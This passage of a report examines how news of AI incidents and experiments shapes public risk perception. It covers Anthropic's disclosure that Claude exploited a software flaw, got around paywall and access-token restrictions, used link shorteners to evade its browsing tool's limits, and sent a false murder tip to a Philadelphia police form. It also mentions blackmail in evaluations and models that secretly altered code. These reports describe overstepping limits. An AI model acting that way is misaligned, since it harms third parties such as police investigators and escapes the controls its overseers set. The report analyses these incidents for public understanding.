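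On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed less serious cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal.

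The case that made the news involved the Philadelphia police. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that on 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect information about open cases. The model filled in the site's form, indicating that it might know something about a murder, and sent it.

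IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Submitted Fake Murder Tip to Philadelphia Police During Test* (2026) reports that the fake tip was flagged as spam and never reached investigators. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) adds that Anthropic told the police about it on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it.

Haiku 4.5 also began the run of perfect scores on the blackmail evaluation. The false tip doesn't contradict that score, because nothing in the task threatened the model or gave it a secret to exploit. The model apparently treated a police form as practice material. A test for dramatic misconduct can miss this kind of carelessness, which may be a more common way for agents to cause trouble.

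### What an incident adds to a test

Researchers had set out to produce the blackmail, but not the false tip. The tip went through a real website and could have wasted a detective's time, and people outside the company can confirm that it arrived. For someone who doubts that AI agents do unwanted things unless researchers leave them few other options, the tip is much stronger evidence than the 84% blackmail rate.

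The incident is weaker evidence than a staged test in other respects. Researchers can repeat a staged test, change one detail and count the results, as Anthropic did with the successor's values. Working out the cause of a one-off incident usually means going back to the laboratory, as Anthropic did with the edited transcript. The tip also came about after an Anthropic process sent a model to random pages on the live internet with instructions to make up things to do, which few customers would ask for.

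The incidents don't establish a rate either. Anthropic found the first three break-ins after searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in a set that this search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as serious. Dividing four by 481 million gives about one in 120 million, which is far too reassuring because only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed enough signs of internet access for a second look, and presumably far fewer also included an instruction to attack something. The base rate depends on how many runs gave Claude both internet access and such an instruction, and that number could be small.

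The October events were real, so the exaggeration in news coverage concerned intent and severity. The headline of Southern (2026), *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, gave both the behaviour and the setting. In the headline of Moon (2026), *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, the phrase "tried to break into" fits the software flaw but not the forms or the shortened links. Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026), which the station tagged as AI-assisted, described "dangerous behavior" that included "targeting government websites". In the Philadelphia case, at least, the model had not picked a target, because the webpage came up at random.

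Several outlets led with the police reaction. Landymore (2026), in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*, stressed their anger, while Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) ran in *Fortune* under a headline quoting the police on "real victims, grieving families". Both are reasonable ways to report a complaint about a real intrusion. A photo caption in IBTimes UK wrongly credited the statement to the police in Chicago. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that the disclosure had prompted a White House directive telling AI companies to secure their systems.

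### Whether alarm serves the companies

A few weeks before the October report, the journalist Karl Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, accused the AI industry and the press of producing "an irresponsible and collaborative *work of fiction*". He objected to reports that treated software as sentient and about to kill everyone, and particularly to the attention given to warnings from someone who had worked at Anthropic for only four months.

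Bode argues that such talk makes the companies' products seem more capable than they are and prepares the ground for laws that protect the companies from competitors. He adds that it distances executives from their own bad decisions and distracts the public from pollution, harm to workers and the automation of systems that already treat people badly. News outlets, in his account, get clicks without challenging anyone powerful. Gefter had made a similar suggestion about advertising in her essay on the TaskRabbit test.

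The people who run the tests respond that they are trying to find problems early. Lynch and colleagues, whose 2026 simulations include models that secretly changed code or helped a user commit fraud, write that "These are not real-world incidents" and call them early warning signs that developers should measure before giving agents more authority. They also advise caution about their failure rates, because they searched for scenarios in which models failed and often tailored the details to the models they were testing. Anthropic says it publishes for the sake of transparency. Days after the blackmail story broke, a Fortune (2025) commentary had defended the company on the same ground and asked whether the backlash would discourage other companies from being as open.

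Bode's criticism is strongest against claims that software has become conscious, which neither the tests nor the incidents support. It is weaker against the tests and incidents, because blackmail and false tips can do harm whether or not the software is conscious. The criticism also fits Anthropic's documents less well than the headlines. Anthropic judged in the system card that Claude Opus 4 posed no major new risk, and it played down the cases in its October report.

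A company that sells a model has reasons both to understate its faults and to advertise its power, so the calm tone of these documents is weak evidence of sincerity. Actions that set the company back are somewhat better evidence. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company temporarily stopped some training and cybersecurity testing, and after the October cases it cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. Bode had written that nobody was really slowing down, but these pauses were real, though partial and temporary.

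Confirmation from outside Anthropic answers the charge better than any argument about motives. The Philadelphia police confirmed the false tip, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. But readers have to rely mostly on Anthropic's account for the 84% figure.

Bode's complaint about distraction would still apply even if every incident were confirmed, because true stories about blackmail and break-ins could also draw attention away from pollution or job losses. Bode presents no evidence that they do, and finding out would require asking readers about each of those harms separately.

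## Experiments on how stories about AI change readers' beliefs

Experiments can test Bode's complaint that talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups read five headlines with their opening lines, which covered warnings of catastrophe, harms that AI is causing now, or its benefits, depending on the group. A control group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines and openings in the manner of *The New York Times*.

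Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes are within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how many points the catastrophe headlines added to or took from each rating, compared with reading no headlines:

| What participants rated | Scale | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
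| AI's capability of causing catastrophe | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

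If the headlines had distracted people from immediate harms, the numbers for those harms would be negative. The only negative one is the drop of 0.42 in the second experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and testing that many at the usual 5% threshold would produce three or four false positives even if the headlines had no effect. After they adjusted for this, the drop narrowly missed the threshold (P = 0.051). In the third experiment, which had more participants and asked everyone about every kind of risk, the difference was small and positive. Only three results were clearly significant after the adjustment, and all were increases: the two for catastrophe on the five-point scale and the one for immediate harms in the first experiment.

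It is fair to conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, a slightly weaker claim than the one in the paper's title. The ratings also address only part of Bode's complaint, because a person can rate every risk higher at once, while front pages have limited space and legislatures have limited time. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but they based their test of distraction on the ratings.

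These experiments also bear on the second of the four predictions about AI stories, that a story will mainly increase concern about harms that resemble it. The catastrophe headlines raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, and their ratings of its capability to cause immediate harms by roughly half to two-thirds as much. The larger effect on catastrophe ratings fits the prediction, though some readers apparently took the headlines as a signal about AI in general. The headlines were about catastrophe as a whole, so the experiments can't show whether the hiring tool story and the blackmail story raise different fears.

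Weaker evidence suggests that the risks people think of depend on the case they are shown. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* surveyed 960 Americans, who responded to scenarios based on real incidents and named a wide variety of risks. Earlier research had suggested that many people know of only a few. But the survey did not compare these respondents with people who had read no scenario.

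### A named victim or a number

Tabi Ward compared stories with statistics in a study for an honours thesis. Ward's team summarised the study in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one short text about an AI risk, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, a harmful chatbot or the design of chemical weapons. Each text had two versions, one about a single victim and one with statistics on the scale of the problem. The researchers drafted the texts with ChatGPT and edited them so that the two versions would match in length and tone. They measured participants' concern about AI risks before and after the reading.

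Concern rose after every text, and it rose 0.06 points more after the versions with a single victim (p = 0.016). Chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large in a sample of this size, but the gap is very small. On a five-point scale, for example, it would be 1.5% of the range.

The rise in concern after reading is harder to interpret than the gap between people who read about victims and people who read statistics. Everyone read about an AI risk, so there was no control group to show how much concern would have risen just because people answered questions about AI twice or guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The gap doesn't have this problem, because the two groups' experiences differed only in the text they read.

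Participants also rated how vivid the text was and how controllable the risk seemed. Vividness accounted for about 0.04 of the 0.06 points and controllability for almost none. Ward and colleagues conclude that a victim increases concern by making the risk more vivid. This is plausible, but they did not vary vividness separately, and participants may have rated a text as more vivid because it had already worried them for some other reason.

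The most compelling text was about a victim of a nerve agent that AI had designed. It was also the only text that described a hypothetical future; the others came from news reports. So a story does not have to be true to be compelling, as the Air Force drone story also suggested. The result gives some support to the third prediction, that stories persuade better than statistics when the threat is severe. But a full test would need to show that the advantage of a victim over a statistic was larger for nerve agents than for milder risks, and the summary gives only the average advantage across all the texts.

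Ward and colleagues compare two ways to raise concern about the danger of advanced AI. One is an abstract puzzle about asking an AI to copy a strawberry cell by cell, and the other describes AI systems earning money and renting hardware until there are billions of them. They expect the second to work better because readers can picture it. By the same logic, the blackmail story should alarm people more than the boat race, which has no victim. Even so, readers' alarm would be a poor guide to which story is better evidence, since the blackmailed engineer did not exist and the boat's behaviour surprised the people who trained it.

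Ward and colleagues say they take no position on whether more concern would be good, and they mention the television series *Chernobyl* as a vivid account that may have gone too far.

### Longer warnings

A few pages of alarming material can change some opinions in one sitting. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou and colleagues gave 100 Americans a "doomsday packet" of excerpts from three published articles and kept the answers of the 97 who passed a reading test. They used Bayes factors to measure the evidence that opinions had changed. A Bayes factor of 10 means the data are ten times as probable if opinions changed as if they stayed the same.

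After reading the packet, people viewed AI's effect on society more negatively (Bayes factor about 147,000) and were less confident that testing can make AI safe (Bayes factor about 37). A Bayes factor measures how strong the evidence for a change is, so a large one doesn't necessarily mean a large change.

The first result is more reliable than the second. Hou and colleagues asked the same question about society before and after people read the story, but they asked different questions about safety testing each time, in the same order for everyone. If the later questions tended to draw more pessimistic answers, confidence would seem to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. The researchers compared these readers' later answers only with their earlier ones, not with the answers of people who had read something harmless.

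The result was inconclusive on whether humans could lose control of AI, the question closest to misalignment. The evidence favoured no change in views about AI replacing human workers (by a factor of about 7) or about how responsible users and developers are for harms. The packet was about catastrophe, so its apparent lack of effect on worries about work fits the prediction that stories mainly affect similar fears. But the same prediction implies that worry about losing control should have risen, and with 97 readers the experiment could not establish whether it did.

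An experiment in May 2024 with about 3,000 American adults had a control group that read only a definition of AI. The other participants also read a mock news article of just over 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI for jobs, health care, public safety and education. On a seven-point scale, the article about risks made people 0.80 points more pessimistic about AI's effects on such areas of life, while the article about benefits made them 0.40 points more optimistic. Reports of harm also affected people more than reassuring reports did in the German vaccine experiments.

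The article about risks also increased support for federal regulation of AI by 0.21 points and reduced trust in science generally by about the same amount. The loss of trust suggests that an alarming text about AI can affect attitudes well beyond AI, much as Kasperson and colleagues would expect of an event that people read as a signal. However, the researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article but applied no equivalent filter to the control group, so the groups may also have differed in patience.

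Very few researchers have asked people for a numerical probability of catastrophe before and after they heard a warning about AI. Kestin and Soares did so at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed the surveys before and after the event.

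Participants estimated how likely future AI is to cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies proceed largely unimpeded. Their average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

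This study is weak evidence about the public. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and started out far more worried than most people. The study had no control group, and the speaker co-wrote both the study and the book. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give higher answers after the talk, although the survey was anonymous.

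The talk also made people more confident in their estimates, especially those who had heard only a little before. Their confidence rose by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares interpret this as a sense of greater clarity. It could equally be a reason for caution, because an hour with one speaker is weak grounds for being much more confident about the fate of humanity.

The first prediction was that a story would raise felt risk more than percentage estimates if people had also seen a clear base rate. None of these experiments tests that, because there is no base rate for human extinction by AI and Soares presented an argument rather than an anecdote. The rise in the Harvard audience's percentages does fit the other half of the prediction, that numerical estimates also rise when people have no base rate to rely on.

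### Good news and doubts about the source

People seem to discount good news about AI, so stories about AI that works may not lower concern, even if frightening stories raise it. In *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, Nikolova and Angrisani (2025) gave 1,491 American adults three short texts about advances in language, medicine and dating. Half read about AI, including a program that detects cervical cancer from images and chatbot companions such as Replika. The other half read about advances in the same fields that did not involve AI.

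Nikolova and Angrisani found that people trusted the AI advances less than the non-AI ones. The gap was smallest in medicine and largest in dating, although medical errors can do more harm. Fear was the main factor in the language gap, while the dating gap depended most on how useful people thought the advance was to society. The two groups read about different inventions, so some of the distrust may have been of the chatbot Replika in particular. The researchers measured trust in each advance but did not ask whether the texts changed anyone's fears about AI.

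Readers who feel alarmed by a story may trust its source less. In *The hype effect*, a newer study of exaggerated news about AI, people who felt more anxious rated every kind of source as less credible. But in the carjacking experiment, people found the extreme version more upsetting and not significantly less accurate. The correlation in *The hype effect* may arise because people who already distrusted the news were more anxious to begin with. If anxiety does cause the doubt, a very frightening AI story could lose some of its effect because readers trust its source less.

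### From one failure to every AI system

People who tell an anecdote about one AI system usually want to make a point about many. *Algorithmic Transference*, by Longoni, Cian and Kyung, studied how readily people generalize from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm. In 13 studies, 3,724 participants learned about a mistake by either an algorithm or a person doing government work, such as calculating unemployment benefits. They then judged a different algorithm or a different person. Participants expected a second algorithm to fail like the first more than they expected a second person to fail like the first. Some of the studies used real news articles.

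Longoni and colleagues base their explanation on the familiar finding that people tend to see members of other human groups as more alike than members of their own. When 300 people rated how far various officials and algorithms belonged to their own group, the officials averaged 5.34 on a seven-point scale and the algorithms 1.86. If AI systems seem alike, people will treat one system's failure as evidence about the others. The researchers tested this explanation by drawing attention to how much AI systems differ, and the results supported it.

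Longoni and colleagues say that people who judge other AI systems by one are overgeneralising, because government agencies build their own systems or buy them from different suppliers. That criticism fits the government software of a few years ago better than chatbots. Many products now run on the same few language models, and Anthropic's study of June 2025 found blackmail in models from several companies, so a reader who took the story of Claude's blackmail as a warning about other models was partly right. But the cheating rates that Gray Swan measured differed enormously between models, and anyone who judged all 20 by one of them could be badly wrong. How far to generalise depends on what the systems have in common, and anecdotes almost never include that information.

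Longoni and colleagues also asked people who had read about one system's failure about a second system, which most of the other experiments did not do. This allowed them to tell whether readers thought badly of that one system or of AI in general, which a survey showing only that people are more worried cannot do. They also found that generalising from one system to others can make people less willing to apply for public services, so a story about one agency's software could deter someone from applying for a benefit from another.

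People may generalise more widely from an algorithm's failure than from a person's, yet condemn it less. Longoni and colleagues cite earlier research in which people felt less moral outrage about discrimination by an algorithm than about discrimination by a person. A reader of the Amazon story might therefore conclude that all hiring software is biased but blame Amazon less than if a manager had marked the women down. That reaction would be better for the company whose software failed than for the rest of the industry.

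### Failures at easy tasks

What people conclude from a failure also depends on how easy the task looks. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people assume tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for AI. A person who can't add two small numbers will probably fail at algebra too, but an AI system may fail at the addition and succeed at the algebra.

To test this, they used 414 problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT, in a version from the GPT-3.5 generation, got 82% of them right, while people got 67%. How hard a problem was for people did not predict whether ChatGPT would solve it, but the 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's answers expected it to do worse on problems that people find hard. The link between human difficulty and expected success should have been close to zero for ChatGPT, but it was about half as strong as among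 222 other participants who predicted a person's answers (0.32 against 0.65).

The participants then saw how ChatGPT had done on another problem. A wrong answer lowered their expectations more if the problem was easy for humans, and a right answer raised them more if the problem was hard for humans.

Dreyfuss and Raux found something similar outside mathematics, with a chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed 905 current or expectant parents real conversations in which the chatbot had misunderstood the question. All the answers were equally useless, but some were understandable mistakes and others were bizarre. In their example, a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy. Advice on where to put the seat would be an understandable mistake, while recommending baby food would be bizarre.

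Of the parents who saw the understandable mistakes, 49% later chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the bizarre ones. Few parents went on to use the chatbot, but the share was again higher among those who saw the understandable mistakes (3.3% versus 1.3%). Most of the chatbot's answers were very useful, so parents who were put off by a bizarre one gave up a good source of advice.

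Many of the best-known AI anecdotes involve failures at tasks that seem easy, such as telling a tank from a cloud or steering a boat toward the finish in a racing game. If Dreyfuss and Raux are right, readers will tend to conclude from such stories that the systems are generally stupid. That could make people too wary of using a program that works well, or too relaxed about what a capable system might do, which is the complacency that Branwen thought the tank story encouraged. Dreyfuss and Raux asked about expected performance, not danger, so the second possibility is untested.

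The blackmail and TaskRabbit stories should have the opposite effect, because deceiving someone or finding leverage over them seems to require intelligence. A reader might reasonably infer from GPT-4's excuse about poor eyesight that it could also navigate a website unaided, when a researcher was doing the clicking. Both kinds of story encourage readers to mistake one striking performance for a measure of general ability.

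People may not extend such conclusions to every subject. Dreyfuss and Raux discuss research by Vafa and colleagues, who found that people used a language model's ability in mathematics to judge its ability in physics, but not in literature.

### Wording and pictures

Critics of AI coverage often object to words that make software sound human, such as "think", "decide" and "hallucinate". In their main experiment, Hou and colleagues tested whether such words affect readers. They took published explanations of language models and of recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films or products, and wrote two versions of each with the same facts. One version said that nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Each of the 718 participants read seven or eight pages.

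The wording made little or no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on whether wording affected belief that AI would equal human teachers. The results for language models alone were less clear. The evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes, weakly favoured an effect on one, and was inconclusive on five, including fear of losing control.

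The doomsday packet changed some opinions but the wording did not, so Hou and colleagues suggest that a text's subject matters more than its style. By that reasoning, replacing "GPT-4 lied" with "GPT-4 produced a false statement" would do less to correct the TaskRabbit story than explaining that a person had assigned the task.

The texts were neutral explanations, though, and human-sounding words may affect readers more in a story with a plot. Saying "the boat cheated" makes a claim about what happened, while saying a recommendation system "influences" shoppers hardly does. Hou and colleagues also acknowledge that small effects could build up over years of reading.

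Other researchers have found that how AI is presented matters in different settings. In an experiment in Germany, 862 people read a news-style article about AI, and machine-like wording made them trust AI somewhat more. Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people delegate mathematics problems to a human or an AI 60 times, learning the result each time. For half of them, the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a person, while the rest saw an unnamed "black box".

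At the end, 34% of the people with the humanlike AI chose it for every task, including the easy ones that humans did better, compared with 15% of those with the black box. The groups were small, and the AI's name and typing changed along with the wording, so the difference may not be due to the verbs alone. Participants also used an AI repeatedly instead of reading about one.

Explicit statements about what AI is may have more influence than the choice of verbs. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) describes a pilot survey in which 250 people answered questions about AI before and after reading one of five one-sentence definitions. Understanding improved overall, and 21% of participants said their idea of AI had changed. The two most effective definitions made people less likely to think of AI as sentient. One stated that AI has no awareness or consciousness,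 while the other only described AI as a computer process for finding patterns in large amounts of data. Everyone read a definition, so part of the improvement may have come from answering the questions a second time.

Frightening material about AI may encourage people to describe it in human terms. Hou and colleagues asked participants to describe a picture of someone talking to a chatbot, and those who read the doomsday packet used more humanlike language afterward than before. The researchers call the evidence for this strong, but they report a Bayes factor of 2.671, which would normally count as weak.

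News stories about AI often come with a picture from a film. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested the effect of such pictures on a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Participants saw no picture or a picture of virtual assistants such as Siri, friendly-looking robots, or menacing film characters, including a Terminator. They also read no message about AI, a sentence saying that it could solve many of the world's problems, a sentence saying that it "could spell the end of humanity", or both.

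The sentences had a small effect on support for AI, while the pictures had no effect of their own. On a scale from 0 to 4, support averaged 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read the frightening one. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who read the hopeful sentence would be more supportive about 55% of the time. People who read no message averaged 2.50, which did not differ significantly from either group.

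The pictures mattered slightly in combination with the words. Support was highest, at 2.70, when the hopeful sentence came with Siri and Alexa, and lowest, at 2.22, when the frightening one came with the film villains. This is relevant to the drone story, which first appeared under a heading about Skynet, whose logo was among the pictures. Participants read only one sentence, which gave them little to connect the pictures with. A full news report about a killer drone might make the connection stronger.

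People who read both sentences averaged 2.55, close to those who read neither. Bingaman and colleagues could not show that the two messages cancelled out, because the effects were too small. Still, most people hear both hopes and fears about AI, so an experiment in which each person reads only one side may exaggerate the effect of any single story.

### The stories themselves

None of these experiments tested the boat race, the TaskRabbit story or any other familiar AI anecdote on its own. The doomsday packet came closest. It may have included the blackmail story, since Anthropic's June 2025 study is among the paper's references, but only alongside other warnings. The texts in the other experiments were mostly about AI's risks in general, mistakes by government software or harms to individual people. The experiments therefore don't show whether the boat race makes people more worried about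 AI, less worried or neither.

The fourth prediction, about corrections, is untested because no experiment in this group told people a false or misleading AI story, corrected it, and measured how much of its effect remained. The drone story would suit such an experiment. One group could read the original report, a second could read the report and the Air Force's denial, and a third could read both and also learn that the simulation was a thought experiment. For the TaskRabbit story, a more useful experiment would compare OpenAI's five bullet points with a version that explains who assigned the task and who operated the browser. Longoni and colleagues came closest to testing a remedy when they reminded people that AI systems differ, but the reminder corrected a general assumption and did not retract the failure described in their story.

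Such experiments would have to be large. If a story had an effect as big as the difference between Bingaman and colleagues' two sentences, researchers would need about 540 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance threshold. Detecting a correction that removed half of the effect would require about 2,200 per version, because halving a difference quadruples the number of readers needed. Hoes and Gilardi's third experiment was big enough for the first comparison but not the second.

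The participants were also mostly American. One exception is *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026), a public dataset from an experiment with 635 Chinese adults. They read mock social media posts about AI risks, whose supposed sources included scientists, governments, AI companies and AI itself. The data include trust in AI and fear of it, but no estimates of how likely any harm is.

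Nearly all of these experiments measured beliefs within minutes of reading. Readers of the report on failing farms were still misjudging the number of failures a week or two later, but none of the experiments shows whether a story about AI would have an effect that lasts that long, or for months. A long study would also have trouble keeping its comparison group from hearing the story. Many people had already heard about the blackmail test, and more would hear about it during the study, so the two groups would grow more alike even if the story had a permanent effect. The boat race would be easier to study because fewer people outside the field are likely to know about it.

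## What opinion polls show about the AI risks people fear

In 2026, polls found that Americans were worried about AI in general, and more worried about what people might do with it than about what it might do by itself. Unlike experiments, which can measure a text's effect on its readers within minutes, polls measure what people believe after years of hearing about AI from many sources. They can't show which story, if any, is responsible for those beliefs.

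### When the pollster names the danger

ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos surveyed 2,545 American adults from 9 to 13 October 2026. News Radio 1200 WOAI's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026) reports that 73% saw a high risk that AI would lead to hacking into secure systems, 65% feared significant job losses, and 57% thought AI was bad for society.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked adults to choose between misuse and loss of control. It found that 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. It also found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. So at least 40% of adults were concerned about human survival but did not name autonomous agents as the greater danger. Some of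 them may have been thinking of people using AI to kill.

Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published on 8 October. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. These answers show people's priorities, not how likely they think the harms are, since people can want protection from a harm they don't expect.

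The options a poll offers also affect which fear ranks first. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a poll in which 29% of respondents chose higher electricity costs as their biggest concern, 24% blackouts and 21% job loss. Without the two options about electricity, more than half of respondents would have had to pick something else.

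People also tend to expect AI to harm others more than themselves. In March 2026, 70% of Americans thought AI would reduce job opportunities in general, but only 30% feared for their own jobs, according to Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026). A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 adults, conducted in October 2025, found a similar gap, with 48.6% considering AI very or extremely risky for society and 34.7% for the average American. The share of people who "fear AI" therefore depends on whose risk the pollster asked about.

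### What people mention unprompted

Open-ended questions avoid the problem of the list because people supply their own answers. For *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026), Pew Research Center asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots were the answer for 29%, while 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The question was about technology, not danger, so it can't show what the other 92% would have pictured if asked to imagine AI going wrong.

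Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) comes closer to that. Between 23 March and 3 April, 1,087 adults spoke their answers into a microphone. Asked how they felt about AI in general, they worried most often about a lack of regulation, job loss, and misinformation and deepfakes. The common theme closest to misalignment was a remark by a few people that even the builders of AI did not seem to be in control of it.

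The polling company YouGov used an AI program to interview people in Britain. Of those interviewed, 32% raised misuse and online harms such as fraud and deepfakes, and 26% raised ethics, fairness and social impact. In the American version, 32% talked about whether AI companies are responsible and trustworthy. People who strongly dislike AI may have declined to talk to an AI interviewer, so these figures could understate concern.

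Discrimination was the subject of many of the stories from 2015 to 2021, but it rarely appears in these answers except as part of a broad theme such as fairness. People mention job loss and misuse whether or not the pollster does, so these are the public fears with the strongest evidence. Human extinction is prominent mainly in polls that ask about it.

### Whether people have heard of the incidents

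Pollsters seldom check whether people have heard a story about AI, though a story can't directly change the mind of someone who hasn't heard it. Slingshot Strategies told participants that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had created and shared huge numbers of sexualised images of women and children, then asked how they felt. The largest group, 34%, expressed outrage, while 13% said they had not heard of the incident. The question didn't ask whether they had, so the true share may be higher than the 13% who volunteered this.

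In August 2026 the research firm Engagious (2026) tested messages about AI in two rounds of focus groups. Before the second round, it replaced references to the heads of AI companies with an account of a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect" because dangers that had sounded speculative in the first round now seemed real.

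That fits the research on availability, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect is. The groups were small and made up of different people, and Engagious rewrote its messages between rounds. It may matter more that most participants had not heard of the incident. If most of the country hadn't either, the incident can't have had much direct effect on national polls that summer.

Neither study included questions about the boat race, the TaskRabbit worker or the blackmail test. A pollster could measure recognition of them cheaply by asking people which incidents on a list they had heard of. The list could include an invented incident to catch people who claim to recognise everything.

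### How the public and experts differ

A German study allows a direct comparison of the main risks, because it asked about each of them in the same way. For Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts each rated 15 statements from a set of 71 about what AI might do within ten years. They rated how likely each development was and how much risk it posed to them personally. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −100 to +100, on which 0 is the midpoint:

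| "In 10 years, AI…" | Likelihood: public | Likelihood: experts | Personal risk: public | Personal risk: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is misused by criminals | +67.7 | +90.5 | +68.4 | +77.8 |
| independently writes news | +55.5 | +81.0 | +50.3 | +70.2 |
| destroys many jobs | +45.7 | +56.5 | +48.7 | +46.4 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | +18.1 | −24.2 | +57.2 | +43.9 |
| prefers certain groups of people | +13.0 | +66.7 | +38.2 | +62.3 |
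| destroys humanity | −19.8 | −76.0 | +42.3 | +30.7 |

The statement about news is only a rough stand-in for misinformation, since AI could write accurate news. The public thought criminal misuse was the most likely and the most risky of these six developments. Loss of control came fourth for likelihood but second for risk, so a poll that asked only about likelihood or only about risk would give a misleading idea of how much it worries people.

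Across all 71 statements, the experts saw less risk than the public (+19.3 against +34.7) and more benefit (+15.3 against −5.2). They also gave risk less weight. Brauner and colleagues used people's ratings of risk and benefit to predict whether those people viewed AI positively. Benefit counted about 3.2 times as much as risk for the experts, and about twice as much for the public. When the researchers compared statements instead of people, the two groups gave risk almost equal weight, and the main difference was that the experts gave benefit more weight.

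The 71 statements include harmless ones, such as AI being humorous, so the overall results don't show that experts are calmer about AI's risks. Experts were more worried than the public that AI would favour certain groups, and rated this 54 points more likely. The gap was about as large for the destruction of humanity, which worried the public more. Stories such as the Amazon hiring tool had evidently not persuaded the German public that biased AI was as likely as experts believed.

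Only about 25 experts rated each statement, so their averages could easily be off by 25 points in either direction. The differences over control, favouritism and extinction are larger than that, but most of the others are not. The experts were also younger, with a median age of 36.5 against 51, and people who choose a career in AI may have liked it from the start.

*Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) had analysed the German public's answers by December 2024, about five months before Anthropic published its first blackmail results. Respondents were already leaning towards the view that humans would lose control of AI.

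### Before and after the famous stories

Comparable long-run data on opinion about AI are rare because most surveys cover only one moment, according to Our World in Data. Spring 2023, when the TaskRabbit and drone stories spread, is especially hard to study. Fox News polls found that 39% of voters in 2023 were confident that the federal government could properly regulate AI, compared with 36% in January 2026. That three-point drop could be chance, and the question was about the government, not about whether AI is dangerous. Even a large change in opinion in spring 2023 would have had several possible causes, since ChatGPT was only months old, OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and technology leaders were publicly comparing AI to nuclear war.

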